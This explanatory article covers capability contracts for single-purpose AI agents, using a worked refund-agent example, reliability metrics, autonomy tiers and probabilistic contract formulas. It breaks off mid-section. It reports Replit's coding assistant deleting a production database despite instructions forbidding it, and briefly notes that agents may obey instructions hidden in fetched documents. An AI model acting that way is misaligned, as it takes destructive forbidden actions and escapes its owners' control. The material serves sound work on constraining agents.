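# Failure modes and capability contracts for single-purpose AI agents

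## What are single-purpose agents and capability contracts?

A single-purpose agent is a language-model system with one defined job, a short list of tools and a limit on what it may do with them. Typical jobs are issuing refunds, changing bookings and processing cancellations. A capability contract is a checkable statement of what such an agent requires from its surroundings, what it delivers when those requirements are met, what it must never do, and what it does when it cannot proceed. Programmers were writing contracts between pieces of software by the early 1990s, and the logic behind them goes back to the 1960s. Their use for agents is recent, and most of the papers date from 2026. The name has not settled, so "agent contract", "behavior contract" and "behavioral contract" all mean roughly the same thing.

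### The loop, the trace and the deployment

A language model alone turns text into more text. A developer makes it into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs it in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the current request. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read order 4417". The software carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops the run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the reasoning a model writes along the way affects things outside the loop only through the tool calls that follow from it.

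Take an invented refund agent for an online shop. It reads an order record, refunds up to $100 and sends larger claims to a person, and it has one tool for each of these. A customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived broken. A correct run could look like this:

| Step | Output of the model | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read order 4417 | Lamp, $64, arrived three days ago, no earlier refund |
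| 2 | Refund $64 on order 4417 | Payment confirmation |
| 3 | Message telling the customer that the money is on its way | Nothing; the run ends |

This kind of ordered record is called a trace. For a $240 lamp, step 2 of the correct trace would be "send the claim to a person".

"Single-purpose" describes a deployment, which is one running configuration of model version, prompt, surrounding software, tools, credentials and environment. The model behind a shop's refund agent doesn't need to be limited to refunds. It can usually also write code and summarise contracts, and it keeps those abilities while it handles refunds. Changing any part of the configuration creates a different deployment, even if the shop still calls it the refund agent.

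The same model can therefore perform differently in a narrow deployment and a broad one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents at a simulated airline service desk and as general assistants. The service desk had 26 tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The general assistant had 165 tasks and could use a web browser, code execution and file tools. Over those two years, reliability rose moderately at the service desk and barely at all for the general assistant. The researchers suggest that the more structured job may make consistent behaviour easier, but add that task difficulty or the evaluation protocol could also explain the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a narrow job, but it does mean that a reliability figure applies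 to a particular deployment and that a buyer can't infer it from the model alone.

### Design by contract

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three papers as the start of the attempt to reason about programs logically: one by Alan Turing in 1949, one by Robert Floyd in 1967 and one by Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation

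P {Q} R

which reads: if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition. Later writers call R the postcondition. For a conventional refund program, P might be "the order exists and nobody has refunded it" and R might be "the customer has the money and the record shows the refund". The formula is conditional on Q finishing at all, as Hoare was careful to note. A program that loops forever never falsifies it.

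Hoare's rule of composition lets a programmer chain such statements. If P {Q1} R1 and R1 {Q2} R, then P {Q1; Q2} R. The first part must produce the condition the second part needs, and if it does, nobody has to look inside either part again. For the same reason, a programmer can replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this logic into a working method and built it into a programming language, Eiffel. He started from the example of a Paris courier who must deliver a package within four hours if the client hands over one of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs. The courier owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the client hasn't paid. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the routine is the supplier, like the courier. A call that violates the precondition means the bug is in the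 caller, while a routine that finishes without meeting the postcondition has a bug itself.

Because a contract assigns blame for each broken condition to exactly one party, the other party doesn't need to check it. Textbooks of the time instead recommended "defensive programming", in which every routine checks everything, including what its caller has already checked. Meyer objected that redundant checks add code, which creates more places for faults.

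The third element is the invariant, a property that must stay true throughout. In Meyer's version, it must hold when an object is created and after every external call, but a routine may break it briefly while running. For an agent, the gaps between tool calls are natural points to check the invariant.

For the refund agent, a precondition might be that the claim includes an order number and an identified customer. A postcondition might be that the customer has received the right amount or the claim has been handed to a person. An invariant might be that the agent never pays out more than $100 in total on the claim. The shop's website is at fault if it forwards a claim without an order number, but the agent is at fault if the claim is complete and the customer gets $46 for a $64 lamp.

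### Assumptions and guarantees

A precondition covers only the state of things before an agent starts, but its surroundings can also go wrong while it runs. The order database may stop responding at step 2, or another employee may refund the same lamp. Engineers who assemble cars and aircraft from other firms' parts have long had this problem, and they developed a broader notion of contract for it. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory. It observes that designers routinely rely on hidden assumptions about the rest of the system, which nobody can check because nobody wrote them down. It also lists missing information about failure modes and failure rates as a recurrent cause of trouble between manufacturers and suppliers. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a component goes wrong, described precisely enough that others can recognise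 it and test for it. "When the order lookup times out, the agent tells the customer that no such order exists" meets this definition, while "The refund agent makes mistakes" is too vague to test.

A contract in this tradition pairs an assumption A, which the surroundings must meet, with a guarantee G, which the component owes if they do. Xiao and his co-authors carry the definition over to agents by treating A and G as sets of traces. An agent satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce lies in

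G ∪ not-A

In other words, in every possible run either the agent kept its guarantee or the surroundings broke the assumption.

Xiao and colleagues use a refund policy as their example. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service wrongly reports a limit of $500 and the agent pays out $240, money is still lost, but the policy service is what needs repair. If the service correctly reports $100 and the agent still pays $240, the agent has broken its guarantee. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish a failed assumption from a broken guarantee. They also distinguish assumptions, which are conditions on the agent's surroundings, from triggers. A customer's refund request is a trigger, an event inside the guarantee that creates a duty to act during the run.

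Under the formula, any behaviour satisfies the contract once the assumption fails, so an author who packs enough into A ("every customer tells the truth") can make almost any agent compliant. Meyer's courier has the same freedom, but this does little harm because a courier would naturally leave an overweight parcel on the counter. An agent with a payment tool may well go ahead and pay. This is a good reason for a capability contract to cover what the agent does when it cannot proceed, which for the refund agent would mean passing the claim to a person.

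### What a language model changes

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Nobody can do that with a prompt. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) attributes this to prompts being written in natural language, with no formal semantics and nothing to enforce them. Small changes of wording matter in practice. Rabanser's group had a model write five paraphrases of each task, and the agents varied substantially in how sensitive they were to the rewording. Most of the same agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, though one would expect such failures to cause more trouble than rewording.

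The same input can also give different outputs. The researchers ran every task five times and, where a model allowed it, set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the choice of words. Results still varied, partly because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 when it succeeds in four runs out of five. Scores were low for all fifteen models.

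Engineers also write contracts for noisy physical systems, but Bhardwaj notes that they usually know how the noise is distributed, as with the bell curve of a sensor's error. A language model's variation comes from the sampling of words and from whatever else is in the context, and it has no such simple description. His contracts therefore set a minimum probability of compliance. This weakens Meyer's rule about blame, because a single violated postcondition proves that a conventional program has a bug, while an agent that issues one bad refund in a thousand may still be within its contract. Checking whether it is takes many runs.

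Song (2026) argues in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that most of what changes an agent's behaviour comes from outside the team that owns it, such as a provider retiring a model version, a policy owner revising a rule, or another department altering a database format. Hoare justified swapping one subroutine for another by a proof that both met the same criterion. No such proof exists for two versions of a language model, and a stronger model isn't automatically a safe replacement. In the Princeton measurements, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and switch between them.

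Song proposes keeping the contract fixed while allowing the prompt and the model to be replaced. Song also redefines the three classical elements of a contract. Preconditions become required evidence and the caller's authority. A postcondition becomes a set of outcomes, any of which is acceptable, and invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but reports no controlled experiment on a named model.

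### Able, permitted, reliable, self-assessed

Much confusion about agents comes from not distinguishing between what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, what it does reliably and what it reports about itself.

In a widely reported incident that Rabanser and colleagues recount, the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The instructions removed the assistant's permission to delete the database but not its ability to do so. Similarly, if the refund agent's $100 limit exists only in the prompt and the payment tool accepts any amount, the agent can still refund $5,000. If the payment tool itself rejects anything above $100, the agent can't refund that much, at least not in one call.

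An agent that can do a task may not do it every time, so researchers measure ability and reliability separately. They measure ability with pass@k, the share of test cases on which at least one of k trials succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each claim right, independently on each trial, its pass@5 is above 99.9% and its pass^5 is 59%. In the Princeton group's view, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work but unacceptable on its own. At the simulated airline desk, the most common violation for all models was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models had markedly fewer violations overall, though another language model judged the results and may have missed some.

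An agent's own account of its work is another kind of evidence. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, whether the agent is more confident after successes than after failures, had generally improved at the airline desk but not for the general assistant, where some of the latest models did worse. The shop needs both, because a refund agent that handles 80% of claims correctly and reports 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help decide which refunds a person should check.

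### Joining two agents

In *Design by Contract*, an interview with Meyer, Venners quotes his warning that in a large system "the individual quality of the various elements involved is not enough". For Meyer, an explicit list of obligations and benefits for each interaction matters most. Song makes a similar point about agents, whose outputs can each look plausible and still combine into something invalid.

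Suppose the shop adds a second agent that closes a case once the customer has the money. Its precondition is "the refund has gone out", but the refund agent's postcondition is only "the refund has gone out or a person has the claim". The agents work together correctly on the $64 lamp, so testing only small claims wouldn't reveal the problem. With the $240 lamp, the refund agent correctly passes the claim to a person, and the second agent closes the case before that person has read it. Hoare's rule doesn't allow the agents to be connected this way, because the first agent's postcondition doesn't imply the second's precondition. By Meyer's rule, whoever connected them is responsible for the bug, and could have found it without running the agents if both conditions had been written down.

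## How is the boundary of an agent's job defined?

The conditions written so far for the refund agent assume everybody agrees on what a refund claim is. But a customer who writes that a lamp "isn't what I expected" may want money, a different lamp or just an apology. Before anyone can hold the agent to a contract, the agent's owner has to write down which requests belong to the job, what the agent may do about them and who takes over when it can't go on. Engineers of self-driving vehicles faced a similar task earlier, and several proposals for agents borrow from their work.

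### From roads to requests

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of an automated car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every use. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose AI models also need a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because they have too many possible uses for a single assessment to cover.

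Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, apply the idea to agents in banks. They cite SAE J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, as a model for both the operational design domain and grading systems by their degree of automation. They also point out that an agent can do many more kinds of things than a self-driving car, so a list of operating conditions can't describe its whole boundary.

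Driving conditions are also easier to specify. An engineer can list weather, road types and speeds in advance, and sensors can measure them during a drive. The engineer can also assign a frequency to each condition, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does for automated trains. The paper shows why frequencies matter with a toy image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures gives 94% accuracy, while reversing the numbers gives 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, its accuracy is 90.7%. A shop's test of its refund agent would be similarly unrepresentative if it used mostly claims for broken lamps when half of the real claims concerned missing parts.

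Requests in ordinary language don't come with such a list, which complicates testing. Testers need to sort inputs into classes whose members behave alike, so that one sample can stand for its class. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this is hard with agents, because two similar requests can set off quite different sequences of actions. In one of their scenarios, a planning system proposes moving two military units: a maintenance unit and a unit protecting the main force, which is an hour away from committing to its attack. Both proposals count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples only the maintenance unit misses the dangerous proposal. Agents also fetch part of their input while running, and a language model may treat text in a fetched document as an instruction. The shop therefore couldn't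 list everything that reaches its refund agent even if it knew every customer message in advance.

Richard and colleagues suggest declaring a limited range of operating conditions and sampling it systematically, as the car industry does. A claim of coverage then applies only to that range, not to everything a user might say. They doubt that this approach transfers easily to war, where an adversary tries to create conditions nobody declared. It is easier to apply in a shop, although fraudsters also look for gaps.

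Another approach starts from written rules. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) had a language model generate test cases from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and regulations. In their pilot, sets of 30 cases built this way covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on a checklist, averaged over five combinations of industry and country. Sets built from invented user types covered 33.1%. Sets from a plain prompt covered about 41%, which wasn't significantly different from the ontology-based result. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist. Even so, the ontology-based sets left more than half of the requirements untested on average, although regulations are already written down.

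Hsu and colleagues make the agent partly responsible for recognising when a request lies outside its domain and then halting, refusing or escalating, which they call boundary detection. A market-research agent, for example, should refuse to act on a margin call. This can in principle handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it relies on the judgement of the same language model that the boundary is supposed to limit.

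A developer can also define the boundary by the agent's actions instead of the requests it accepts. Customers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the refund agent has only three tools, and software can check every call to them without understanding the conversation. Richard and colleagues recommend such checks for high-consequence actions, but they caution that a goal written in natural language is usually too vague to enforce. For example, software can enforce "no payment above $100" but not "be fair to customers".

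### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues combine several of these answers in a document that they call an Agent Reliability Profile. Their paper is a working draft from September 2026, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, and they have yet to compile Profiles for real deployments. The core of a Profile is a claim that an agent works reliably within a stated scope. For a deployment D, the scope is

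S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the controls around the agent. The full Profile adds the evidence for the claim, graded by who produced it, and an expiry date. Each element of the scope has to be specific enough that an observation could prove it wrong.

The autonomy tier depends on what the agent does and on the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when it cannot continue:

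| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | None needed, as the person is already in charge | Drafting a summary of an earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one by one | The person, continuously | Drafting one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously | Filling in a loan application, with a pause before each change to a system |
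| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined trigger occurs | The person, after a handoff | Closing low-risk trading alerts and escalating the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards | Approving or declining card payments within milliseconds |

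A deployment gets the status U, for unprofiled, if its owner hasn't specified the limits, the fallback or the permitted actions.

A company can't establish a tier just by choosing a setting. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept every proposal by reflex, without edits, a deployment claimed as T2 counts as T3, even if the software still asks for approval. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and recording whether they catch it, with the proposal blocked before it can do harm. At T3, the tests focus on whether the agent asks for help at the right moment, how soon a person takes control, and what the agent does in the meantime. People who watch a competent automatic system tend to become slow and disengaged, so Hsu and colleagues think a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable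 human fallback.

The operational design domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from complaint handling to tax-loss harvesting, and expect the list to grow. They think a standard can set only the headings, and each institution has to fill them in for its own agents. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps operating after it leaves its domain.

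Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard their results are to undo. They range from reading (A1) through drafting (A3), writing to internal records (A5), contacting outsiders (A7) and moving funds (A9) to creating further agents (A12). This part of the claim is false if the agent's access rights cover any class outside A⁺, even one it has never used. An inspector can therefore refute it by reading a list of permissions, without running the agent.

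Everything outside A⁺ is already off limits, but the prohibited set identifies actions that an agent must not even attempt in testing. In the worked example, an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts must not file reports with the authorities or contact customers, and attempting either in testing is enough to withhold the Profile. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it shows that the agent would have taken the prohibited action if nothing had blocked it.

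The controls form several layers. The model may have to write out a plan before acting. Its tools may have narrow credentials and transaction caps, the surrounding software may log every call and hold some for approval, and the environment may allow a rollback. Multi-agent systems and shared platforms each need an additional layer. The control claim fails if a control appears in the documentation but not in the running configuration. A Profile doesn't certify that the controls are strong enough, because Hsu and colleagues leave that decision to the institution and its regulators.

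### Deployments and platforms

A Profile, like a reliability figure, applies to a deployment and not to a model or a product. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. They add a named owner and the time when the configuration was in force to the parts of a deployment already described. If the agent can call on a second agent, the Profile also has to cover what the second agent may do on its behalf.

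Large companies increasingly let employees build agents on a shared platform, which makes this one-by-one approach harder to apply. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. At the payments company Stripe, a single agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continually create and modify their own agents. Separate Profiles would also miss faults in the parts that agents share. For example, a credentials template that grants too much access would affect every agent on the platform but appear in none of their Profiles.

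Hsu and colleagues want the platform to have a Profile of its own, the Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling for everything that runs on it. Under it, no session may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a defined gate. The software must make actions outside a stated set unavailable, since a policy forbidding them isn't enough. No session may reach data outside its authorised context, and the platform must keep an unalterable record of each session's permissions.

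The ceiling applies to every session, so a single counterexample refutes it. A breach also voids the Profile of every agent that relies on the platform. In return, each Profile can refer to the platform's controls without new proof. The ceiling covers only containment, so an agent can stay below it and still refund the wrong customers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme concentrates risk in one claim, and that nobody has settled how to test such a claim adversarially across many agents.

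### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal draw the boundary with a different set of elements, which they call the agent operational envelope:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas in which the agent may reason, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, Γ the regulatory rules, and Λ the level of autonomy, from L0 to L3. One example is an agent that works as a compliance analyst at a US financial company. It may flag suspicious transactions, file reports with the authorities and escalate cases, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. One of its safety properties forbids it from telling a customer that the company has reported them as suspicious.

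Φ and Γ are the main additions to the Profile's scope. A list of action classes can't express the ban on revealing a report if the agent may otherwise write to customers, because the ban depends on the content of the message. Tuan and Sanyal count a recorded run as compliant if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject matter is within Σ and all conditions in Φ and Γ hold.

That rule doesn't include Λ, so an agent at L0, which needs approval before every action, could act without asking and still comply. A step-by-step check can also miss a duty that the agent never carries out. For example, a compliance agent that has to report cash transactions above $10,000 could read about a $12,000 deposit and then stop, without having taken a forbidden step. Tuan and Sanyal write this kind of duty in temporal logic, a notation with a symbol for "eventually", but they introduce it separately from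 the envelope.

The envelope has no counterpart to C, so a limit that exists only in the prompt looks the same as one that the payment tool enforces. That difference mattered when Replit's assistant deleted a database. The envelope also lacks a separate list of prohibited actions and a full account of the fallback at each level. A separate certificate covers expiry and the link to a particular model version. The pilot compared ways of generating test cases, so it doesn't show whether writing an envelope keeps an agent within its job.

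The autonomy scales don't match either. An L2 agent in Tuan and Sanyal's scheme acts alone within its limits and escalates when its confidence is low, roughly like a T3 agent in Hsu and colleagues' scheme. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a third scale, from 0 to 4, on which level 2 means that a person approves each consequential action, much as at T2. A buyer who hears "level 2" therefore needs to ask which scale it refers to. In *AI-GRACE*, the level is only a summary, and the detailed list of permissions takes precedence. That list can set different conditions for different actions. For example, the paper's fictional banking assistant reads a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for every payment.

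### The boundary of the refund agent

With some invented details, the Profile's four elements could look like this for the refund agent:

| Element | Refund agent | Observation that would falsify the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy tier | T3: settles claims up to $100 alone; a person takes over larger or unclear ones | Claims sent to a person lie unread for days |
| Domain | Damaged or faulty goods from the shop's own stock, claimed by signed-in US customers within 30 days of delivery | The agent refunds an item that an outside seller sold through the site |
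| Actions | Permitted: read orders (A1), assess claims (A2), pass them on (A4), write to the customer (A7), refund an order (part of A9). Prohibited: edit orders, close cases, change access rights, create agents | The agent's credentials also allow it to edit orders |
| Controls | The payment tool caps the total per claim at $100 and pays only to the original card; a log records every call | The cap is in the prompt but not in the payment tool |

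A refund falls under A9 because money leaves the shop. A9 also includes bank transfers of any size, so the $100 limit has to be listed among the controls. The payment tool has to apply that limit to the total paid on a claim, because a cap on each call would allow two $64 refunds, or $128.

Suppose a customer has received $64 for the lamp and adds, in the same claim, that a $40 vase from the order broke too. The total would be $104, so the payment tool would reject the second refund, and the agent should pass the claim to a person. The boundary is sharp because software only has to add two numbers. It stays sharp as long as the shop defines a claim by something software can read, such as the order number. Otherwise the customer can open a second claim for the vase and get the $40.

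Another customer writes that the lamp works but the brass is darker than in the photo. The order, amount and action are all within bounds, so no control would stop a refund, but deciding whether the lamp is faulty takes judgement. The shop can give the agent examples, and it can test how vague its rule is by having two employees independently sort the same old claims. Hsu and colleagues plan to check their vocabulary in a similar way, by having different reviewers classify the same deployments. If the two employees often disagree about darker brass, the shop hasn't yet defined the boundary and can hardly blame the agent for getting such claims wrong.

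A third customer writes: "The lamp gave my daughter an electric shock. Please refund the $64." This request fits every element in the table. The lamp is faulty, the price is under the cap and the order is the shop's own. Most shops would still want a person to see the message, because other customers may own the same lamp and a careless reply could have legal consequences. The agent could pay and end the run without breaking the written boundary, so the shop has to change the boundary. It could add a trigger that escalates any message that mentions an injury. The payment tool can't apply this trigger, so the language model would have to recognise an injury even when a customer writes that the lamp "bit" someone. An unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of an employee's time, so the shop can instruct the agent to pass on anything that might involve an injury.

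## What does a capability contract contain?

The refund agent's boundary defines which claims it may handle and which actions it may take. A capability contract adds what the agent must look up before it pays, how a run may end, and which mistakes the shop will tolerate. Three designs from 2026 each start from a different problem. Bhardwaj's design addresses agents that follow their rules only most of the time. Song's addresses the need for rules that outlast any particular prompt or model. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses agents that keep spending money because nothing stops them.

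### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

Bhardwaj writes a contract as

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions, I the invariants, and G the governance rules. Invariants are conditions on the state, which includes the conversation so far and everything the tools have returned. Governance rules are conditions on single actions. The refund agent's $100 limit per claim is an invariant, because checking it requires a running total. "Never call the tool that edits orders" is a governance rule, because software can check it from the call alone.

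A single violation of a hard rule breaks the contract, but a violation of a soft rule is allowed if the agent returns to compliance within a fixed number of steps. The rules differ because the agent can correct only some violations later. In the shop, it can make up for a curt message with a polite one, but it can't recover $240 by sending another message.

R, the recovery mechanism, assigns corrective actions to violations of soft rules. The software might first add a reminder to the prompt, then reduce the agent's autonomy, then call a person and finally end the session. If R contains no action for the situation, the software hands the problem to a person immediately.

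A capability contract is a structured text file. A typical rule names a field and a comparison, such as "refund total, at most 100". More complicated rules can use arithmetic and logic but no loops or functions, so nobody can hide a program in a contract. A rule such as "stay polite" fits this format only if another component first turns politeness into a value.

Bhardwaj then defines what it means for an unpredictable agent to satisfy a contract. Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the share of soft rules. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start,

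P[C_hard(t) = 1 for all t from 0 to T] ≥ p

and

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some step t′ between t and min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

The agent must get through at least a share p of sessions without breaking any hard rule. In at least a share p of sessions, it must also recover every time it breaks more soft rules at once than the tolerance δ allows, within k steps and before the session ends. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 where safety is at stake and thinks 0.90 may be enough for an agent that only gives advice.

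Suppose the refund agent has three hard rules and four soft ones. The soft rules require it to be polite, keep messages under 120 words, name the order, and leave no uncorrected promise about when the money will arrive. The shop chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.25 and k = 2. C_soft must then be at least 0.75, so the agent may break one soft rule at a time but not two.

| t | What the agent does | C_hard | C_soft |
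| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Reads order 4417 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Asks for a photo of the lamp, curtly | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Replies, curtly, that the money will arrive today | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | After a reminder from the software, withdraws the promise, still curtly | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Refunds $64 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Sends a polite confirmation | 1 | 1 |

The soft score falls too low at step 2, so the agent has until step 4 to recover, and it recovers at step 3. The session passes both the hard and soft constraints. If the agent had paid out $240 at step 4, C_hard would have dropped to 2/3 and the session would have failed regardless of any later step.

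One good session doesn't establish that the agent satisfies the contract. Suppose p = 0.95, so each condition must hold in at least 95% of sessions. If 970 out of 1,000 sessions contain no hard violation and 940 contain no unrepaired soft violation, the agent meets the hard condition but not the soft one. Since each condition can fail in 5% of sessions, an agent that satisfies the contract can still have a hard violation or an unrepaired soft one in 10% of sessions, if the two kinds of failure occur in different sessions.

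The soft condition allows frequent violations. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, an agent can break the same rule at every step of every session, and with k = 1, it can break all ten at every other step. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that some descriptions of the framework wrongly present the condition as a fixed cap on deviation.

The wording of a rule also matters, because the software scores each step separately. If the shop had written "this message promises no date" as a rule on actions, the software would have counted the agent as recovered as soon as it did anything else, such as reading an order, even though the customer would still expect the money today. In the table, a promise therefore counts as a violation until the agent withdraws it.

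Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery can help. If an agent complies at each step with probability q = 0.99, independently of other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery works with probability r = 0.95, the chance that the agent repairs every violation is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

The 37% is the chance of no violation at all, while the 95% is the chance that no violation stays unrepaired, so the two aren't directly comparable, though Bhardwaj presents them as the difference between an unreliable agent and one that a company can deploy. R doesn't apply to hard rules, so they gain nothing from it. To keep a hard rule through 99% of 100-step sessions, the agent would need to comply with it about 99.99% of the time at each step. That is a good reason to have software block such violations,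 which is what Bhardwaj's library for enforcing these contracts is meant to do.

The design has no separate part that specifies the result. Bhardwaj derives the postcondition from the other parts, as the set of final states in which all invariants hold. An agent that reads the order and then stops would therefore comply, as it would with the operational envelope, unless the contract's author adds a rule about how every claim must end.

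### Rules that don't name their implementation

Song starts each contract from the result. A contract covers one consequential decision and has one trigger, one set of required evidence, one limit of authority and one accountable owner. A change in any of these requires a separate contract, so refunding a lamp and closing the case would need two.

The contract has six blocks. The opening block gives its name, version, status and owner. The "situation" block describes the trigger, preconditions, exclusions and acceptable outcomes, which can include a justified refusal to decide. "Grounding" specifies the required evidence, how fresh it must be and which source takes precedence when two conflict. "Behavior" specifies what the agent must do, what it must not do and when it must stop. "Interactions" covers what the agent needs from other agents and what it must provide to them. "Acceptance criteria"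 sets the pass rates a new version must reach.

Each rule has a permanent number, such as R01 or R02. If the owner retires R04, nobody reuses the number, so an old test or log entry that cites R04 still refers to the original rule.

A capability contract never mentions the software that implements it. Rule R04, for example, states that the agent never pays more than $100 on a claim, but doesn't name the tool that applies the cap. The payment tool's configuration, the test scripts and the alerts all cite R04, but the rule doesn't refer to any of them. Engineers can therefore rename the tool without editing the contract, whose version changes only when the required behaviour does. The head of customer service can also read and approve the contract without knowing how the software works.

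The drawback is that the contract alone doesn't show whether anything enforces R04. The Agent Reliability Profile, by contrast, includes the controls in the claim. Song wants an automatic check that every rule has at least one scenario and one automated evaluator. That would catch a rule nobody tests, but a shop can have a test for the cap without having implemented it.

Song allows three verdicts on a run: pass, fail and indeterminate. Ordinary code grades what it can, such as whether a cited record exists, and a language model grades the rest, such as whether the explanation matches the evidence. If the grader can't reach a conclusion, the run counts as a failure under safety and abstention rules, because otherwise an agent whose runs are hard to grade could look safer than it is. Under quality rules, testers leave the run out of the pass rate and report it separately.

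### Missing evidence is not a negative answer

In Song's clearest example, a program has to find 600 kW of electricity for data centres across two sites. Site B has 400 kW to spare, and the record for site A is missing. A common programming shortcut replaces a missing value with zero, so the program adds 0 and 400 and reports a shortage of 200 kW. The shortage may not exist, because site A might have 1,000 kW available.

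If the record for site A exists and contains a zero, the shortage is real. A program that uses the shortcut reports the same shortage when the record is missing, even though it has no evidence for it. Song's corrected version reports a shortage of 200 kW when the zero is verified. When the record is missing, it reports insufficient evidence, names site A and leaves out the allocation figures.

The software labels the outcome of every required lookup as a value found, nothing found, a failure, or a result too old to use. Finding nothing counts as a negative answer only if the source covers everything it would need to cover, so the contract has to state whether each source does. For example, an empty refund history in the shop's payment system means that nobody has refunded the lamp only if the system records every refund, including those made at the shop's counter.

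Song distinguishes three ways for an agent to stop short of an answer, and the electricity example can illustrate all of them:

- To **abstain** is to withhold a conclusion because required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. The agent reports that it can't tell whether there is a shortage until it has the record for site A.
- To **escalate** is to pass the decision to an accountable person. If somebody has to commit the power within the hour, the agent sends the request to the capacity manager and mentions the missing record.
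- To **clarify** is to ask the caller what they meant. If the request is for "the northern sites" and site A might or might not be one of them, the agent asks.

The distinction helps whoever has to fix the problem. Frequent abstentions suggest bad data, frequent escalations suggest risky requests, and frequent questions suggest that callers don't know how to phrase what they want. An agent could avoid every mistake by never deciding anything, so Song counts the cases in which the agent had the evidence and authority to decide but stopped.

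Song's electricity program is ordinary code with no language model. Its tests ran in under 0.05 seconds, which shows that software can make the distinction with little computation. The program doesn't show that a language model will follow the label when it writes its answer, or that the answer will reach the user unchanged. Song warns that a website can still display "insufficient evidence" as a green card marked "Confirmed".

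### Budgets for tokens, time and money

An agent can follow every rule so far and still never finish. Ye and Tan recount a press report from late 2025 about a research system with four agents. For eleven days, two of them kept asking each other for clarification, and the team noticed only when it received a bill for $47,000.

Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

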